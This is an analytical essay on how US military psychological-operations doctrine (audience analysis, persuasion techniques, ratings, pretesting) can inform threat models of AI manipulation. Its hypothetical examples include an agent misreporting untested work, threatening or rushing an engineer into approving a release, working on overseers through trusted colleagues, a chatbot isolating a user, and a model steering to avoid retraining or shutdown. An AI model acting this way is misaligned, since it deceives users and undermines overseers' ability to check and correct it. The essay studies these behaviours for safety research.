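# Military Psychological Operations Doctrine as a Source for AI Manipulation Threat Models

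## Background: what the manuals are and what an AI threat model is

Psychological operations (PSYOP) are planned military activities that convey selected information to foreign audiences to influence their emotions, reasoning and ultimately behaviour. Leaflets that tell soldiers how to surrender are a familiar example, but PSYOP also uses radio broadcasts, loudspeakers, posters, text messages and conversations with village elders. The United States armed forces have described how to conduct these operations in a long series of manuals, and soldiers call such published guidance doctrine.

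AI safety researchers want to know how a language model might influence people in ways those people would object to if they could see what was happening, who is most exposed, and what would prevent it. A threat model is a structured answer to those questions. The manuals are a tempting source for one because few institutions besides the military have had to break influence down into steps that a young sergeant can follow and a commander can approve.

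Doctrine describes how an armed force intends to operate, but it is poor evidence of how well its methods work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Psychological Operations Test Military Aptitude* quotes a 2004 Army evaluation of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, which concluded that "PSYOP produced much less than expected and perhaps less than claimed." The manuals can provide categories for a threat model, but experiments are needed to determine whether the methods succeed.

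### What counts as a psychological operation

The official definition of psychological operations (PSYOP) has barely changed in twenty years. The U.S. Army's *Psychological Operations Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures* (2003), a how-to manual for PSYOP soldiers, defines them as influencing an audience's "emotions, motives, objective reasoning" and ultimately its behaviour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Military Information Support Operations*, the 2014 manual for all the services, repeats this definition and adds that the change should favour the originator's objectives.

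The audience must be foreign, but it can be neutral or friendly as well as hostile. When the same soldiers give out safety information inside the United States after a natural disaster, the Joint Chiefs give the task a different name and do not count it as PSYOP. An air strike may terrify people, but it is a psychological operation only if its primary purpose is to influence attitudes and behaviour. This test causes problems when applied to AI, because an AI system can influence people without anyone having had that purpose.

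PSYOP differs from two related activities, public affairs and military deception. Public affairs gives factual information to the press and the public, at home and abroad. Military deception aims to mislead enemy decision makers about American capabilities, intentions and operations. The line between PSYOP and public affairs is fairly clear in doctrine, though the Joint Chiefs want the two to reinforce each other. The line between PSYOP and deception is much less clear, because a psychological operation can be entirely truthful but PSYOP units may also help to mislead an enemy. When they do, the Joint Chiefs ask commanders to weigh the gain against the credibility they could lose with the media and local people.

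### The manuals and their standing

The current American term is again PSYOP. In 2010 the Pentagon replaced it with "military information support operations" (MISO), partly to escape the older term's bad connotations. A Department of War memorandum of 2 December 2025, *Changing the Term Military Information Support Operations Back to Psychological Operations*, reversed that with immediate effect and set the end of fiscal year 2026 as the target for completing the change. The two terms mean the same thing, and older statutes still use MISO. Army writers have also returned to PSYOP. For example, *The U.S. Army's Bold New Approach to Psychological Operations and Cognitive Warfare* (Wasickanin, 2026) uses it throughout an account of the branch's reformed training.

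The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, lists a newer publication, JP 3-53, in place of the 2014 joint manual. Only holders of a military access card can open JP 3-53. The U.S. Army's *Influence Process Activity* (2024), which covers the analysis of target audiences, is open to anyone. The edition before the 2014 joint manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Psychological Operations* (2010), is also easy to find.

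| Text | Issuer | Date | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| FM 33-1 | U.S. Army | last edition 1993 | Historical |
| FM 3-05.301 | U.S. Army | December 2003, revised August 2007 | No longer current; the cover restricts it to government agencies and contractors, but a copy is public |
| JP 3-13.2 | Joint Chiefs of Staff | January 2010; new edition 2014 | Public; absent from the March 2025 chart |
| FM 3-53 | U.S. Army | January 2013 | Parent manual of the Army's 2024 texts |
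| TM 3-53.11 | U.S. Army | February 2024 | Cleared for unlimited public release; replaced an edition of June 2022 |
| JP 3-53 | Joint Chiefs of Staff | on the March 2025 chart | Current joint manual; access card needed |
| AJP-3.10.1 | NATO | 2014 edition | Public through the British Ministry of Defence |

The 2003 text is the fullest public account of the procedure, but it is out of date. Its 439 pages cover choosing an audience, designing and testing a message, and judging the result. The Army's 2024 manual was the first of a planned set. As of February 2024, the companion volumes on planning, preparing, executing and assessing had not yet been published, and the Army was relying on a special text from December 2014, which outside organisations have to request.

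The age of the 2003 manual probably matters little for threat modeling. The U.S. Army's *Tactical Psychological Operations Detachments and Teams Guide* (2024), a training text for small units, changes the number of steps and the rating scale but keeps the main categories (vulnerability, susceptibility, accessibility). Secrecy is a bigger limitation. The 2024 guide is unclassified by design and so omits some techniques. A threat model built from the open manuals covers only the techniques that the Army was willing to print or that were leaked or released.

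### The seven phases

Both public editions of the joint manual divide the work into the same seven phases, which look like this in the 2014 version:

1. **Planning.** Staff write a programme that sets out the objectives, the possible audiences, the themes to stress and avoid, and whether and when the United States will acknowledge being the source.
2. **Target audience analysis.** Analysts study each approved foreign group to judge whether messages could move it and whether it could then bring about the wanted result (the 2003 Army manual takes ten steps over this, the 2024 one eight).
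3. **Series development.** Staff design a "series", which means all the messages and actions aimed at one audience for one supporting objective, such as "TA reports insurgent activity to local authorities", where TA stands for the target audience.
4. **Product development and design.** Writers and designers make the individual leaflets, broadcasts or videos, and pretest them to see whether people understand and accept the argument.
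5. **Approval.** The series goes up a chain of officers, and production may not begin until the one with final authority agrees.
6. **Production, distribution and dissemination.** Units print or record the material, move it to the people who will deliver it, and deliver it.
7. **Evaluation**, which the 2014 edition renames assessment. Staff compare what the audience does with the supporting objective, and try to separate the effect of the messages from everything else going on.

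The last phase is the hardest, as one of the Joint Chiefs' own examples shows. In June and July 2012 a five-person team in Guatemala, with three Marines, helped to plan and develop five radio messages for people in and around the coastal areas. The team chose radio because nearly every household owned one. The messages told listeners that the two governments were working together against drug traffickers, and answered a rumour that the Americans had come to invade. The Joint Chiefs credit the broadcasts, reporting that within weeks the smugglers had shifted their routes and hostile propaganda had declined. But the same operation was also intercepting fast boats and seizing cocaine by the ton, which gave smugglers good reason to change routes regardless of the broadcasts.

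### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

The official definition lists both emotions and objective reasoning as things to influence, but a threat model for AI needs to distinguish between them. Suppose an AI agent has written a change to a company's software, and an engineer has to decide whether to approve it.

If the agent explains the change and shows the test results, it is using persuasion, because it offers reasons and evidence that the engineer is free to find unconvincing. If it reports that the tests passed when it never ran them, it is using deception, which plants a false belief. Coercion acts directly on the engineer's choice through a threat, such as a warning that the agent will release the engineer's private messages unless the change goes through.

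Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning. For example, an AI agent might truthfully tell an engineer that the release is an hour away and that two senior colleagues have already approved similar changes, so that the engineer feels hurried and slightly intimidated and skips the check. A reviewer who looked only for false claims would miss the manipulation.

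The boundaries of manipulation are disputed, and two cases matter here, deception and appeals to emotion. Many philosophers count deception as a kind of manipulation because a lie gets round a person's judgement by giving it false premises. The two are still worth separating, because a reviewer can catch a lie by checking a statement against the facts but has no such check for flattery or false urgency. Appeals to emotion are hard to classify because they can also give people good reasons to act. One worked example in the Army's 2024 manual concerns adolescents who collect explosives from unexploded shells to sell. A poster that frightened them off would work through fear, but it would also give them an excellent reason to stay away. Fear that matches the danger helps people reason well, but an appeal to emotion becomes manipulative when the speaker uses it to stop them reasoning.

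Military doctrine includes a defence of crossing these lines. The Joint Chiefs open one chapter by quoting the historian Philip Taylor, who asks whether talking a man into dropping his weapon is really worse than shooting him. The argument has force in war, where the alternative to persuasion is shooting, but it does not carry over to chatbot users, who face no such alternative.

### What a threat model contains

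The term "threat model" comes from computer security. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, to whom, by what means and under what conditions. A useful one also describes what evidence would show the harm taking place. For example, a retailer might instruct its customer-service model to stop people cancelling subscriptions, and the model might invent a deadline for a discount. The harm is the money customers spend on subscriptions they had decided to cancel, and those who cannot easily reach a human are the most exposed. An investigator could look for this harm by comparing the deadlines in the transcripts with the retailer's real offers.

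Doctrine already has terms for several parts of such an entry. The target audience is the person exposed. Accessibility is whether a message can reach that person, and through which medium. Susceptibility is how far a given argument could influence them. Audience effectiveness is the audience's power to carry out the wanted behaviour once persuaded. AI discussions are most likely to miss this last term, which matters because a persuaded engineer with release authority can put a faulty model in front of millions of people, while a persuaded shopper loses the price of a month's subscription. From here on, "vulnerability" has the meaning given in the U.S. Army's 2024 manual, which is any characteristic, motive or condition of an audience that can help to influence its behaviour, such as an unmet need for work. It does not mean a flaw in a system, as it does in computer security.

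The means of influence match less closely, because most of the seven-phase process assumes a fixed product that someone can draft, pretest, approve and then print by the thousand. A chatbot writes each reply for one person, in response to what that person has just said. The closest military equivalent is a soldier talking to a local leader. The Army's 2024 guide for tactical teams calls face-to-face communication "historically the most effective means of influence", though also one of the most difficult, but it gives no data to support the ranking. If the ranking is right, the seven phases give the least coverage to the most effective method, which is also the one closest to conversational AI.

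### Three situations, and two kinds of target

Manipulation by an AI system can arise in three quite different ways, and a single transcript may not reveal which of them produced it.

**A person directs a model to manipulate.** A government, a company or a fraudster uses the model to pursue an objective. Doctrine fits this case best because there is a planner and a chosen audience, and the model takes over some of the analysis, writing or delivery. The evidence is in the instructions and in the conduct of whoever gave them.

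**Training a model for approval can make it manipulative.** Developers often train a model to produce more of the replies people rate highly. If flattery or false reassurance earns better ratings than honest advice, training can strengthen it even though nobody asked for it. In military terms, evaluation directly shapes the messages, without a planning phase or anyone choosing the objective. The purpose test that excludes the air strike would also exclude this case, which is a good reason not to apply that test to AI. An investigator has to examine what the training rewarded and how the model's behaviour changed.

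**A model manipulates for an aim of its own.** Here, "aim" means that the model's behaviour steers consistently towards some outcome that neither its developer nor its user requested, such as avoiding being retrained or shut down. It need not imply consciousness or feeling. Much of the doctrinal vocabulary applies again because there is again a planner, although no commander directs it. This case is the hardest of the three to establish because an investigator first has to rule out both a hidden instruction and a side effect of training.

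It also matters whom the AI model is influencing. Users are the people who talk to it or rely on its work. Overseers are the people or systems, including other AI models, that evaluate, approve, monitor or correct it. The roles can overlap, since a user who clicks a thumbs-up under a reply also plays a small part in oversight if the developer trains on those clicks.

Doctrine has a close counterpart to an AI model's users, the foreign civilian with a radio, but none to its overseers. The first person to judge a finished series is the commander of the unit that made it, and this review depends on the unit not running an operation on that commander. A model that misleads its evaluators is like a unit that does run one.

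## Choosing a target: the US Army's ten-step audience analysis

Soldiers begin target audience analysis, the second of the seven phases, with a supporting objective and a rough list of people who might bring it about. Chapter 5 of the U.S. Army's 2003 manual describes the ten steps of the analysis. An analyst works through them and fills in a worksheet, and writers and designers then base every leaflet or broadcast in the series on that worksheet.

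The analyst writes down the objective, narrows the audience, and lists the conditions these people live under and the needs those conditions create (vulnerabilities). The analyst then chooses lines of persuasion and symbols, rates the audience's susceptibility, accessibility and effectiveness, and lists events that would suggest the effort had worked or failed (impact indicators).

The Army publishes a sample worksheet set in an imaginary country called Cortina. The United States and its coalition partners want blue-collar factory workers there to cooperate with their troops, while an armed group, the Cortina Liberation Front, is killing workers. The sample shows how the categories fit together and, in places, how easily an analyst can confuse them.

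### One behaviour, one audience

In step one, the analyst records names, dates, a series number and the supporting objective. The rest of the analysis depends on that objective. In the U.S. Army's example, the target audience (TA) is the student body of Sarajevo University. An analyst who has studied the students for the objective "TA votes in democratic elections" must start again for "TA uses National Bosnia Bank", because the same people have different beliefs and needs when it comes to banking.

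A threat model for AI should follow this rule and give each behaviour its own entry, because it makes little sense to call a user vulnerable in general. Someone who would never give a chatbot a bank password might still let it talk them into another hour of conversation.

In step two the analyst narrows the audience. Its members should share similar conditions and vulnerabilities and have some connection to the objective, and they must be able to carry out that objective. Families and circles of friends, which the Army calls primary groups, are often unsuitable. Their members have strong bonds, prefer information from one another and tend to shun it from outsiders. The groups are also small, and many lack the power to change much.

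The Army prefers to target secondary groups, such as political parties and professional associations, which people form to achieve a shared goal. That goal gives soldiers an existing need to appeal to. Members readily accept information from outside, and the groups are usually large enough to matter.

Looser collections of people make worse target audiences. Members of a category share a demographic trait and perhaps nothing else. A tight definition helps, and the Army approves of "subsistence farmers growing coca to supplement income, Chapare region, Bolivia". Members of an aggregate share only a location, and they almost never make a good audience. Everyone in New York City may face the same taxes, but New Yorkers feel and act very differently about them. By this standard, the Cortina specimen is a weak example because its audience is only "blue-collar factory workers", with no age, town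 or employer.

The argument against targeting families depends largely on the messenger being an outsider. A chatbot that someone consults every day may not be an outsider, and the advice to choose a different target would then apply poorly.

Narrow audiences also make results easier to interpret. In *Falling Short in Measures of Effectiveness*, Holzmann and O'Connell imagine a campaign to win Americans over to women serving in combat units. If it moves Democrats one way and Republicans the other, a survey of the whole country could show no change. They report that doctrine recommends at least four levels of specificity, but that units often ignore this recommendation because the analysis is too shallow, the mission needs flexibility or commanders want broad messages.

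Holzmann and O'Connell also concede that following the rule for a whole country would require too many series to be feasible, each with its own slow approval. They propose that officers approve a broad series and that soldiers target and measure its messages group by group. A language model could draft all the narrow series quickly, but approval would take just as long. None of this shows that narrow targeting persuades people better, which experiments would have to test.

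### Powerful people and trusted people

The U.S. Army singles out two kinds of individual. One is the "center of gravity," a person or small group with a great deal of power over others. Persuading one can have very large effects, but the Army expects their susceptibility to be low because they are powerful. Its example is the secretariat of the Korean Workers' Party's Central Committee, which was almost impossible to influence but could perhaps have ended Kim Jong Il's rule.

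"Key communicators" are the people an audience turns to for information or help interpreting it, such as teachers, religious figures and town elders. Soldiers use them when they cannot reach an audience directly, or when the audience would more readily believe someone it knows. In Cortina, the analyst picks Ken Applewhite, host of a radio talk show called "Defending the Republic".

This distinction is useful for thinking about AI systems that work inside organisations. Suppose an agent is trying to get a manager to release a piece of software. The manager has the power to release it but may rely on one senior engineer's opinion, so the agent could try to influence the engineer instead. An investigator who read only the agent's messages to the manager would miss this. The Army's claim that powerful people are hard to influence is less secure, since it comes with no evidence, and a director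 who hears mostly from subordinates might be quite easy to flatter.

### Conditions and needs

Step three concerns conditions, which are existing elements that affect the audience but that it has limited control over. The U.S. Army divides each condition into three parts. The stimulus is an event, an issue or a characteristic of the audience. The orientation is what people think and feel about the stimulus, given their attitudes, beliefs and values. The behaviour is what they visibly do, or fail to do, as a result.

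In Cortina, the stimulus is the rising number of workers whom the Liberation Front has killed. The workers suspect that their support for the government made them targets (orientation). Their support is falling (behaviour). The Army treats this as a formula for predicting how people whose orientation is known will react to a new stimulus, such as the arrival of American troops. But one way it suggests to find the orientation is to look at how people reacted in the past, which works well enough while attitudes are stable but badly when a major event has just changed them.

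To collect conditions, the analyst turns the objective for the target audience (TA) into a question, so "TA votes in elections" becomes "Why doesn't the TA vote now?" The analyst does most of the early research at a desk far from the country, with little or no access to the TA. The analyst numbers each condition and gives its source so that a reviewer can check it. The Cortina example lists seventeen conditions, and the Army warns that real lists run to many pages.

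In step four, the analyst identifies what the target audience (TA) needs. The 2003 definition of vulnerability is narrower than the 2024 one because it covers only an unfulfilled or perceived need. The Army says of such a need, "If the TA strives to satisfy it, PSYOP can use it."

To rank needs, the Army starts with Abraham Maslow's hierarchy, which puts physiological needs at the bottom, followed by safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. Maslow held that people must satisfy each level before they move up. The Army says the hierarchy works very well for most Western cultures, but that other cultures order needs differently and people under great stress may abandon the order altogether. It gives the example of soldiers, who are trained to override basic needs for the sake of the group. This is a large exception, because psychological operations often address enemy soldiers.

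As an alternative to Maslow's hierarchy, the Army sorts needs into critical, short-term and long-term, and lets regional experts adjust the order. This is a modest improvement, because the new categories still follow Maslow's order. Critical needs are mostly biological, short-term needs correspond to his safety and belonging levels, and long-term needs correspond to his top two levels. The Army offers no data to support either his hierarchy or its own categories.

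Needs can also conflict. Someone may have to choose between two attractive candidates, want to eat ice cream without gaining weight, or dread both the dentist and the toothache. The Cortinian workers want protection, but if they cooperate with the coalition, the Liberation Front may attack them more. The analyst has to predict how they will resolve this conflict, because an argument that ignores their fear of reprisals is unlikely to persuade them.

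Finally, the analyst decides what to do with each need. Soldiers exploit strong needs that favour the objective and play down needs whose satisfaction would hinder it. If a relevant need is weak, they may strengthen it before exploiting it. The Army lists creating vulnerabilities among the uses of a line of persuasion. An AI threat model should therefore include vulnerabilities that the system creates as well as those users already have. For example, a companion chatbot could make a user lonely by discouraging them from seeing friends, then offer itself as the cure.

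### Building the argument

A line of persuasion (step five) consists of a main argument, supporting arguments, an appeal and a technique. In Cortina, the main argument is that coalition forces will help the national army protect innocent citizens and restore stability. The supporting arguments include the government's invitation to the coalition and a published exit strategy. The analyst chooses appeals to tradition and self-interest. The techniques are to compare life with and without cooperation and to remind the workers that they have accepted American military help before.

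The appeal is the overall approach or tone. The U.S. Army lists six common ones:

- legitimacy, which can rest on authority, reverence, tradition or loyalty
- inevitability, which often works through fear, as in "surrender or die"
- in-group against out-group
- bandwagon, or the wish to belong and conform
- nostalgia
- self-interest

The Army names fifteen techniques for presenting the supporting arguments. Several give the audience something to reason with, such as statistics, specific instances, explanations and comparisons. Others try to persuade without giving reasons, such as "glittering generalities", which the Army defines as emotional words that convince "without being supported by fact or reason", and "name-calling", which it defines as an attempt to arouse prejudice. "Insinuation" plants suspicions by hints, "transference" shifts praise or blame from one party to another, and "simplification"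 reduces a matter to right and wrong. Testimonials can include quotations taken out of context, which brings them close to deception.

The remaining techniques can be used honestly or dishonestly. A speaker can truthfully present a course of action as the least of evils, and an illustration can clarify a point or distort it. "Plain folks" means adopting the audience's manner of speaking, and "presenting the other side" means conceding minor points to win over cynics.

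The Army puts all fifteen techniques in one list, without separating those that inform people from those that bypass their judgement. This makes sense if the only question is what works. Anyone using the list to label an AI system's replies would have to make that distinction themselves, and for about a third of the techniques they would need to check the facts as well as the wording.

Step six adds symbols, which are pictures, sounds or short texts that convey the argument. Each symbol must suit the argument, and the audience must recognise it and know what it means. The Army advises using familiar symbols, because its units rarely have the time or money to establish new ones, and warns that patriotic symbols may offend when outsiders use them. The Cortina analyst recommends showing the Cortinian falcon flying beside the American eagle, even though the audience suspects the coalition of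 being an occupying force.

### Three ratings

The next three steps each produce a number from 1 to 10, but the U.S. Army's explanations of what the numbers mean differ from step to step.

| Rating | Susceptibility to a line of persuasion | Accessibility through a medium | Audience effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One or two exposures will be enough | Extremely effective | Full power to achieve the objective |
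| 8–9 | Minimal exposure over a short time | Very effective | Much power |
| 6–7 | Multiple exposures over a medium time | Largely effective | Some power |
| 4–5 | Multiple exposures over a long time, and may still fail | Somewhat effective | Limited power |
| 2–3 | Will probably fail whatever the exposure | Largely ineffective | Extremely limited power |
| 1 | Will fail | Extremely ineffective | No power |

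**Susceptibility** is rated separately for each argument and audience. The Army describes it as "how well a vulnerability can be manipulated", and gives an example using its own trainees in 2001. The objective was to get them to follow all rules and regulations. An appeal to duty scored 5, because trainees who felt that the rest of the Army saw them as children had not yet developed much pride in belonging to it. The threat of punishment scored 6, because trainees knew they were now more accountable but had seen offenders get off lightly. The promise of privileges scored 8, because trainees had lost their music, television and civilian clothes and could earn some of them back.

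Two classes polled immediately after 11 September 2001 rated the appeal to duty 9 and the promise of privileges 5. This reversed the earlier ranking, so an analyst relying on the old worksheet would have picked the weaker argument. The Army reasonably concludes that analysts must keep reviewing their work.

The comparison is less reliable than it looks, however. The Army attributes the earlier scores to analysts and says they held for many classes, but the later scores came from the trainees themselves, so the change of rater could account for part of the rise from 5 to 9. Trainees in uniform that September also had strong reasons to tell a pollster that duty motivated them. The Army gives no figures on whether they broke fewer rules.

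To assess **accessibility**, the analyst finds out which media people actually use, why they use them, how closely they pay attention, and whether they are alone at the time. The two most important measures are reach, the number or share of the audience that receives a medium at least once in a fixed period, and frequency, how often one member receives it. The Army warns against measuring reach by counting equipment. If 50 people share one television and 25 regularly watch it, the reach is 50 percent.

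The Cortina analyst's figures show how reach, frequency and credibility feed into a rating:

| Medium | Reach | Times a week | Credibility with the workers | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television | 94.5% | 7 | High for news, low for short spots | 8 |
| FM radio | 73.6% | 4 | Generally credible | 7 |
| Text messages | 88.6% | 18 | Credible | 6 |
| Newspapers | 63.2% | 2 | Significant problems | 5 |
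| AM radio | 99.6% | 11 | Almost none | 4 |

AM radio reaches nearly everyone but ranks last because hardly anyone believes it. Text messages score a point lower than FM radio, even though they beat it on reach and frequency and are no less credible. The analyst's reason is that a text leaves only a fleeting impression. That may be right, but the ranking can't be derived from the figures, and the Army calls this rating subjective.

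Chatbots would score well here almost automatically, because the user opens the conversation and attends to the answers. The Army expects people who actively seek information to take in more of it than people who have a radio on in the background.

The Army illustrates **audience effectiveness** with the objective "TA does not provide food to the enemy" and four possible audiences. Chicken farmers score 4, vegetable farmers 6, convenience store owners 3 and produce wholesalers 8. If a unit can address only two, it should choose the wholesalers and the vegetable farmers. The Army does not explain the scores, though presumably a wholesaler controls far more food than a convenience store owner.

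The Army lists physical, political, economic, legal, sociological and psychological restrictions on what an audience can do. An audience asked to vote, for example, might score 6 because it has the right to vote but lives far from the polling stations and regards voting as giving in to its oppressors. Soldiers can do little about the distance, but they can sometimes weaken the social objection.

The Cortina example confuses willingness with power. The analyst gives the factory workers 8 for audience effectiveness because they want protection, are patriotic and think well of the military. Those are reasons to expect them to be willing, but they have little bearing on what the workers have the power to do. If the Army's own model answer makes this mistake, people writing AI threat models probably will too. Anyone who combines the two ratings into a single "vulnerable user" score will tend to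 overlook people such as the engineer with release authority, who may be hard to influence.

Step ten lists the impact indicators that soldiers look for after release. These should be observable and measurable, with a baseline figure for comparison. In the Cortina example, a positive indicator is workers offering information to coalition troops, and a negative one is workers joining the Liberation Front. Indirect indicators include more attacks on workers by the Front's death squads, which would suggest that the enemy had noticed a change. The example is admittedly abbreviated and gives no baselines.

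### What the numbers can bear

All three ratings are ordinal, meaning they show order but not the size of the differences. An 8 ranks above a 4 but is not twice as high. This isn't a problem for the food suppliers, because the analyst only needs to pick the top two from a single list.

Choosing a target involves more than one list of ratings, and chapter 5 contains no rule for combining them. Suppose the produce wholesalers scored 8 for audience effectiveness and 2 for susceptibility, while the chicken farmers scored 4 and 5. Adding the ratings puts the wholesalers ahead, 10 to 9, but multiplying them puts the chicken farmers ahead, 20 to 16. Neither calculation is valid on an ordinal scale, so the analyst must still rely on judgement, and the numbers make that judgement look firmer than it is. The Cortina specimen lists its ratings side by side without combining them.

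The chapter also contains no check on whether the ratings are accurate. The analyst must explain each rating, which helps a reviewer spot bad reasoning. But the U.S. Army does not ask a second analyst to rate the same audience independently, or ask anyone to compare a rating later with what happened. The definitions would make that comparison difficult. A susceptibility rating of 7 means that people are expected to be persuaded after "multiple exposures over a medium time period", but the definition doesn't give a number of exposures, a length of time or a share of the audience, so almost any result would fit.

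Units may also not have followed the procedure faithfully. In *Strategic PSYOP Management*, a master's thesis by an Army captain, Sokoloski (2005) calls the doctrine for managing campaigns "superficial and not followed". Sokoloski mainly criticizes the people above the analysts. Commanders, ambassadors and officials in Washington decided what an operation would look like with little study of the environment, which left less for audience analysis to decide. Sokoloski also wanted planners to study competitors, as a marketing department would. The ten steps include no separate step for rival persuaders, although the Liberation Front was also sending messages to the Cortinian workers.

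The separate questions behind the scores are worth using in an AI threat model, because someone assessing a chatbot can look for different evidence on each. Adopting the scores as well isn't worthwhile, at least without data to support them.

### What the Army changed in 2024

The U.S. Army's 2024 manual keeps most of these questions but rearranges them into eight steps.

| 2003 | 2024 |
|---|---|
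| Header data | Still on the worksheet, no longer a step |
| Audience selection | Step 1: organisations, demographic sets, leaders and key communicators |
| Conditions: stimulus, orientation, behaviour | Step 3: causes and effects of current behaviour |
| Vulnerabilities: needs | Step 4: motives, cultural factors, demographics and symbols |
| Lines of persuasion | Step 7: arguments only; appeals and techniques come later, in series development |
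| Symbols | Part of step 4 |
| Susceptibility, 1–10 for each line of persuasion | Step 5: 1–5 for the audience |
| Accessibility, 1–10 for each medium | Step 6: 1–5 for each channel, plus a credibility rating |
| Audience effectiveness, 1–10 | Step 2: "achievability", 0–5 |
| Impact indicators | Step 8: assessment criteria with thresholds |

The most useful change is that the Army now assesses audience effectiveness, renamed "achievability", early in the analysis. If an audience scores 1 or 2, or if the analyst cannot rate it (0), the Army advises considering another audience before going further. This partly solves the problem of combining ratings, because an analyst can apply a minimum score without arithmetic.

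The Army also considers effect size, meaning how much the audience would advance the wider goal if it did everything asked of it. In the Army's example, militias from the Red and White tribes commit 90 percent of the sectarian violence in an area and Blue militias commit 10 percent, so even a perfectly successful campaign among the Blue militias could remove only a tenth of the violence.

Audience selection now starts from behaviour. Primary actors are the people who engage in the behaviour, such as planting roadside bombs, and secondary actors are those who influence them. (The terms no longer refer to primary and secondary groups.) As a result, the 2024 manual lists militia members' families among the people who might sway a fighter, whereas in 2003 the Army thought families were unpromising audiences.

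The doctrine no longer names Maslow, though analysts still sort motives into critical, short-term and long-term. It now puts more emphasis on rewards and penalties, especially immediate ones. The Army observes that few people will walk a tightrope but many smoke, because the harm from smoking comes later. In another of its examples, men earn $500, almost a month's wages, for each bomb they plant and detonate. The analyst suggests paying as much or more for reports of bomb-planting, and telling the men that troops are hunting bomb-planters. The messages contain little argument and mostly tell people how soldiers have changed the situation.

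Tying a message to something people need can become coercion. The Army suggests that hungry people would pay more attention to messages about roadside bombs if food deliveries depended on clear roads. Soldiers who say this give people a good reason to help if the bombs really do stop the lorries, but it would be coercion if the lorries could get through and soldiers held them back. AI agents that can act as well as talk raise the same problem, because an agent that can delay a payment or withhold a file can create the circumstances that its messages then describe.

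In 2003, analysts rated susceptibility for each argument after they had written it. Now they rate the audience's susceptibility before any argument exists, using four factors: the risks people see in the desired behaviour, the rewards they see, how well it fits their beliefs, and how far they trust the source. Naming the factors is an improvement, because two analysts who disagree can find out where. But the scale is built as if all four rise and fall together, and in the Army's main example they do not. Part-time militia fighters who desert risk an attack by their comrades and lose income and prestige, but they also escape prison or death and can go home to their families. The analyst rates them 2, a score meant for low rewards and low-to-moderate risks, although both are higher than that here.

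The theory behind the new step comes from research on persuasion. People have a "latitude of acceptance" around what they already believe, and the Army advises moving them in small steps just beyond it. The Army also distinguishes a peripheral route, where people take a trusted source's word without much thought, from a central route, where they weigh the message against what they know. The central route takes more effort on both sides but produces more lasting change. The Army considers coerced compliance the least durable. If this is right, manipulation that relies on haste or trust should often wear off sooner than honest persuasion, but a brief effect is enough when the target only has to click "approve" once.

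The Army is more open about uncertainty than before. It calls its conclusions forecasts, admits that attempts to predict human behaviour have often failed, and compares the analysis to tracking a storm, which gets more accurate as information comes in. Weather forecasters improve partly by scoring old forecasts against the actual weather. The Army wants later assessments to feed back into the analysis, but the manual contains no procedure for scoring the old ratings.

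The Army's method tracks an audience's progress in more detail, through six stages: awareness, understanding, attitude, preference, intention and behaviour. Holzmann and O'Connell recommend a similar model from marketing. Each stage has a threshold, which improves on a bare list of indicators, but the numbers still need care. In the Army's voting example, past turnout is 30 percent and the goal is a "50% increase over baseline". That could mean 45 percent or 80 percent, and only a later line shows that it means 80. The threshold for intention, the stage before behaviour, is that 70 percent of the audience registers to vote, so an audience could pass it with too few registered voters to reach 80 percent turnout.

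## Testing and measuring a message: surrender leaflets in 1944–45 and 1991

An analyst fills a worksheet with predictions about what an audience needs, which argument will persuade it and how it will interpret a symbol. Soldiers can check some of these predictions by showing a message to a few people before release (a pretest), questioning the audience afterwards (a posttest) and watching what the audience does.

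Nobody can say with any confidence how many prisoners the surrender leaflets persuaded in the campaigns against the German army in 1944–45 and the Iraqi army in 1991. Such leaflets should be among the easiest messages to test, because the intended behaviour is obvious and soldiers can interview those who surrender in prison camps. Both campaigns produced plenty of prisoners to question.

### Trying a message before release

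Chapter 7 of the U.S. Army's 2003 manual starts with basic questions, such as whether people know what the symbols mean, whether a colour offends them, and whether radio would work better than a leaflet. Small mistakes in these areas can turn an audience against the sender. The Federation of American Scientists gives an example from Christopher Lamb's 2005 review of PSYOP in recent operations. In 2003 an American officer made posters that mocked Saddam Hussein, for example by portraying him as Homer Simpson. Iraqis were furious, and U.S. forces suffered casualties in the conflict that followed. Showing a draft to a few Iraqis first would probably have prevented this.

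Pretesting requires a translated message, so the Army also checks the translation. It prefers to have one translator put the message into the audience's language and another translate it back into English, and then to resolve the differences. It warns against asking a reviewer "What do you think of this translation?", because a polite reviewer may play down serious mistakes. It advises soldiers to go through the text word by word and ask what the translator has added or left out.

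Testing a draft before senior officers review it for approval lets them see the results with the draft and spares them from reviewing one that failed. But if they then change the wording, someone has to translate it again. A provocative draft could also cause a disturbance during testing, before any senior officer has seen it.

The Army prefers surveys to other methods of testing because they question the audience directly. It describes several ways to choose whom to ask:

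- **Simple random sample.** From an alphabetical list of 1,000 villagers, the soldier draws a number from one to ten as a starting point and then takes every tenth name.
- **Stratified sample.** The soldier divides the villagers into 200 wealthy, 600 average and 200 poor people, and draws 50 from each group.
- **Cluster sample.** The soldier picks a region, then a country within it, then a district, and finally individuals. (The Army's example picks the Baltic states out of the Commonwealth of Independent States, which they never joined.)
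- **Quota sample.** The soldier interviews fixed numbers of farmers, students, labourers and merchants, taking whoever is available.
- **Accidental sample.** The soldier interviews whoever walks past a street corner.

The stratified sample works well for comparing rich and poor but can mislead anyone who pools the answers. Suppose a leaflet convinces 80 percent of the wealthy, 80 percent of the poor and only 20 percent of those in between. In the pooled sample, 60 percent of people are convinced (90 of 150), but in the whole village the figure would be 44 percent (440 of 1,000). The soldier has to weight each group by its real size, a step the Army's explanation leaves out.

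The Army also says that a larger sample gives more valid results. A larger sample reduces chance errors, but it doesn't correct a bias in who gets asked. The Army points out that a street corner near a factory attracts different people from one near an exclusive department store, and interviewing a thousand people outside the factory would not remove that bias.

The advice on writing questions is sensible. Interviewers should begin with easy factual questions, place sensitive ones between neutral ones, and avoid leading ones such as "Your country's leader should resign, shouldn't he?" Closed questions, which offer fixed answers, suit units that are short of time. Open questions take longer to analyse but let people explain their answers.

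### People who stand in for the audience

Surveys need time and access to the audience, and the U.S. Army admits that the typical PSYOP unit seldom has either. Its soldiers cannot survey enemy troops in their barracks, so they have to find stand-ins.

A panel of representatives can have from 5 to 100 members. Ideally they belong to the audience, but they may also be prisoners, defectors, refugees or others who used to belong to it. Soldiers can interview them one at a time or bring 5 to 15 of them together to discuss a draft. A group discussion is faster, but people tend to side with the majority.

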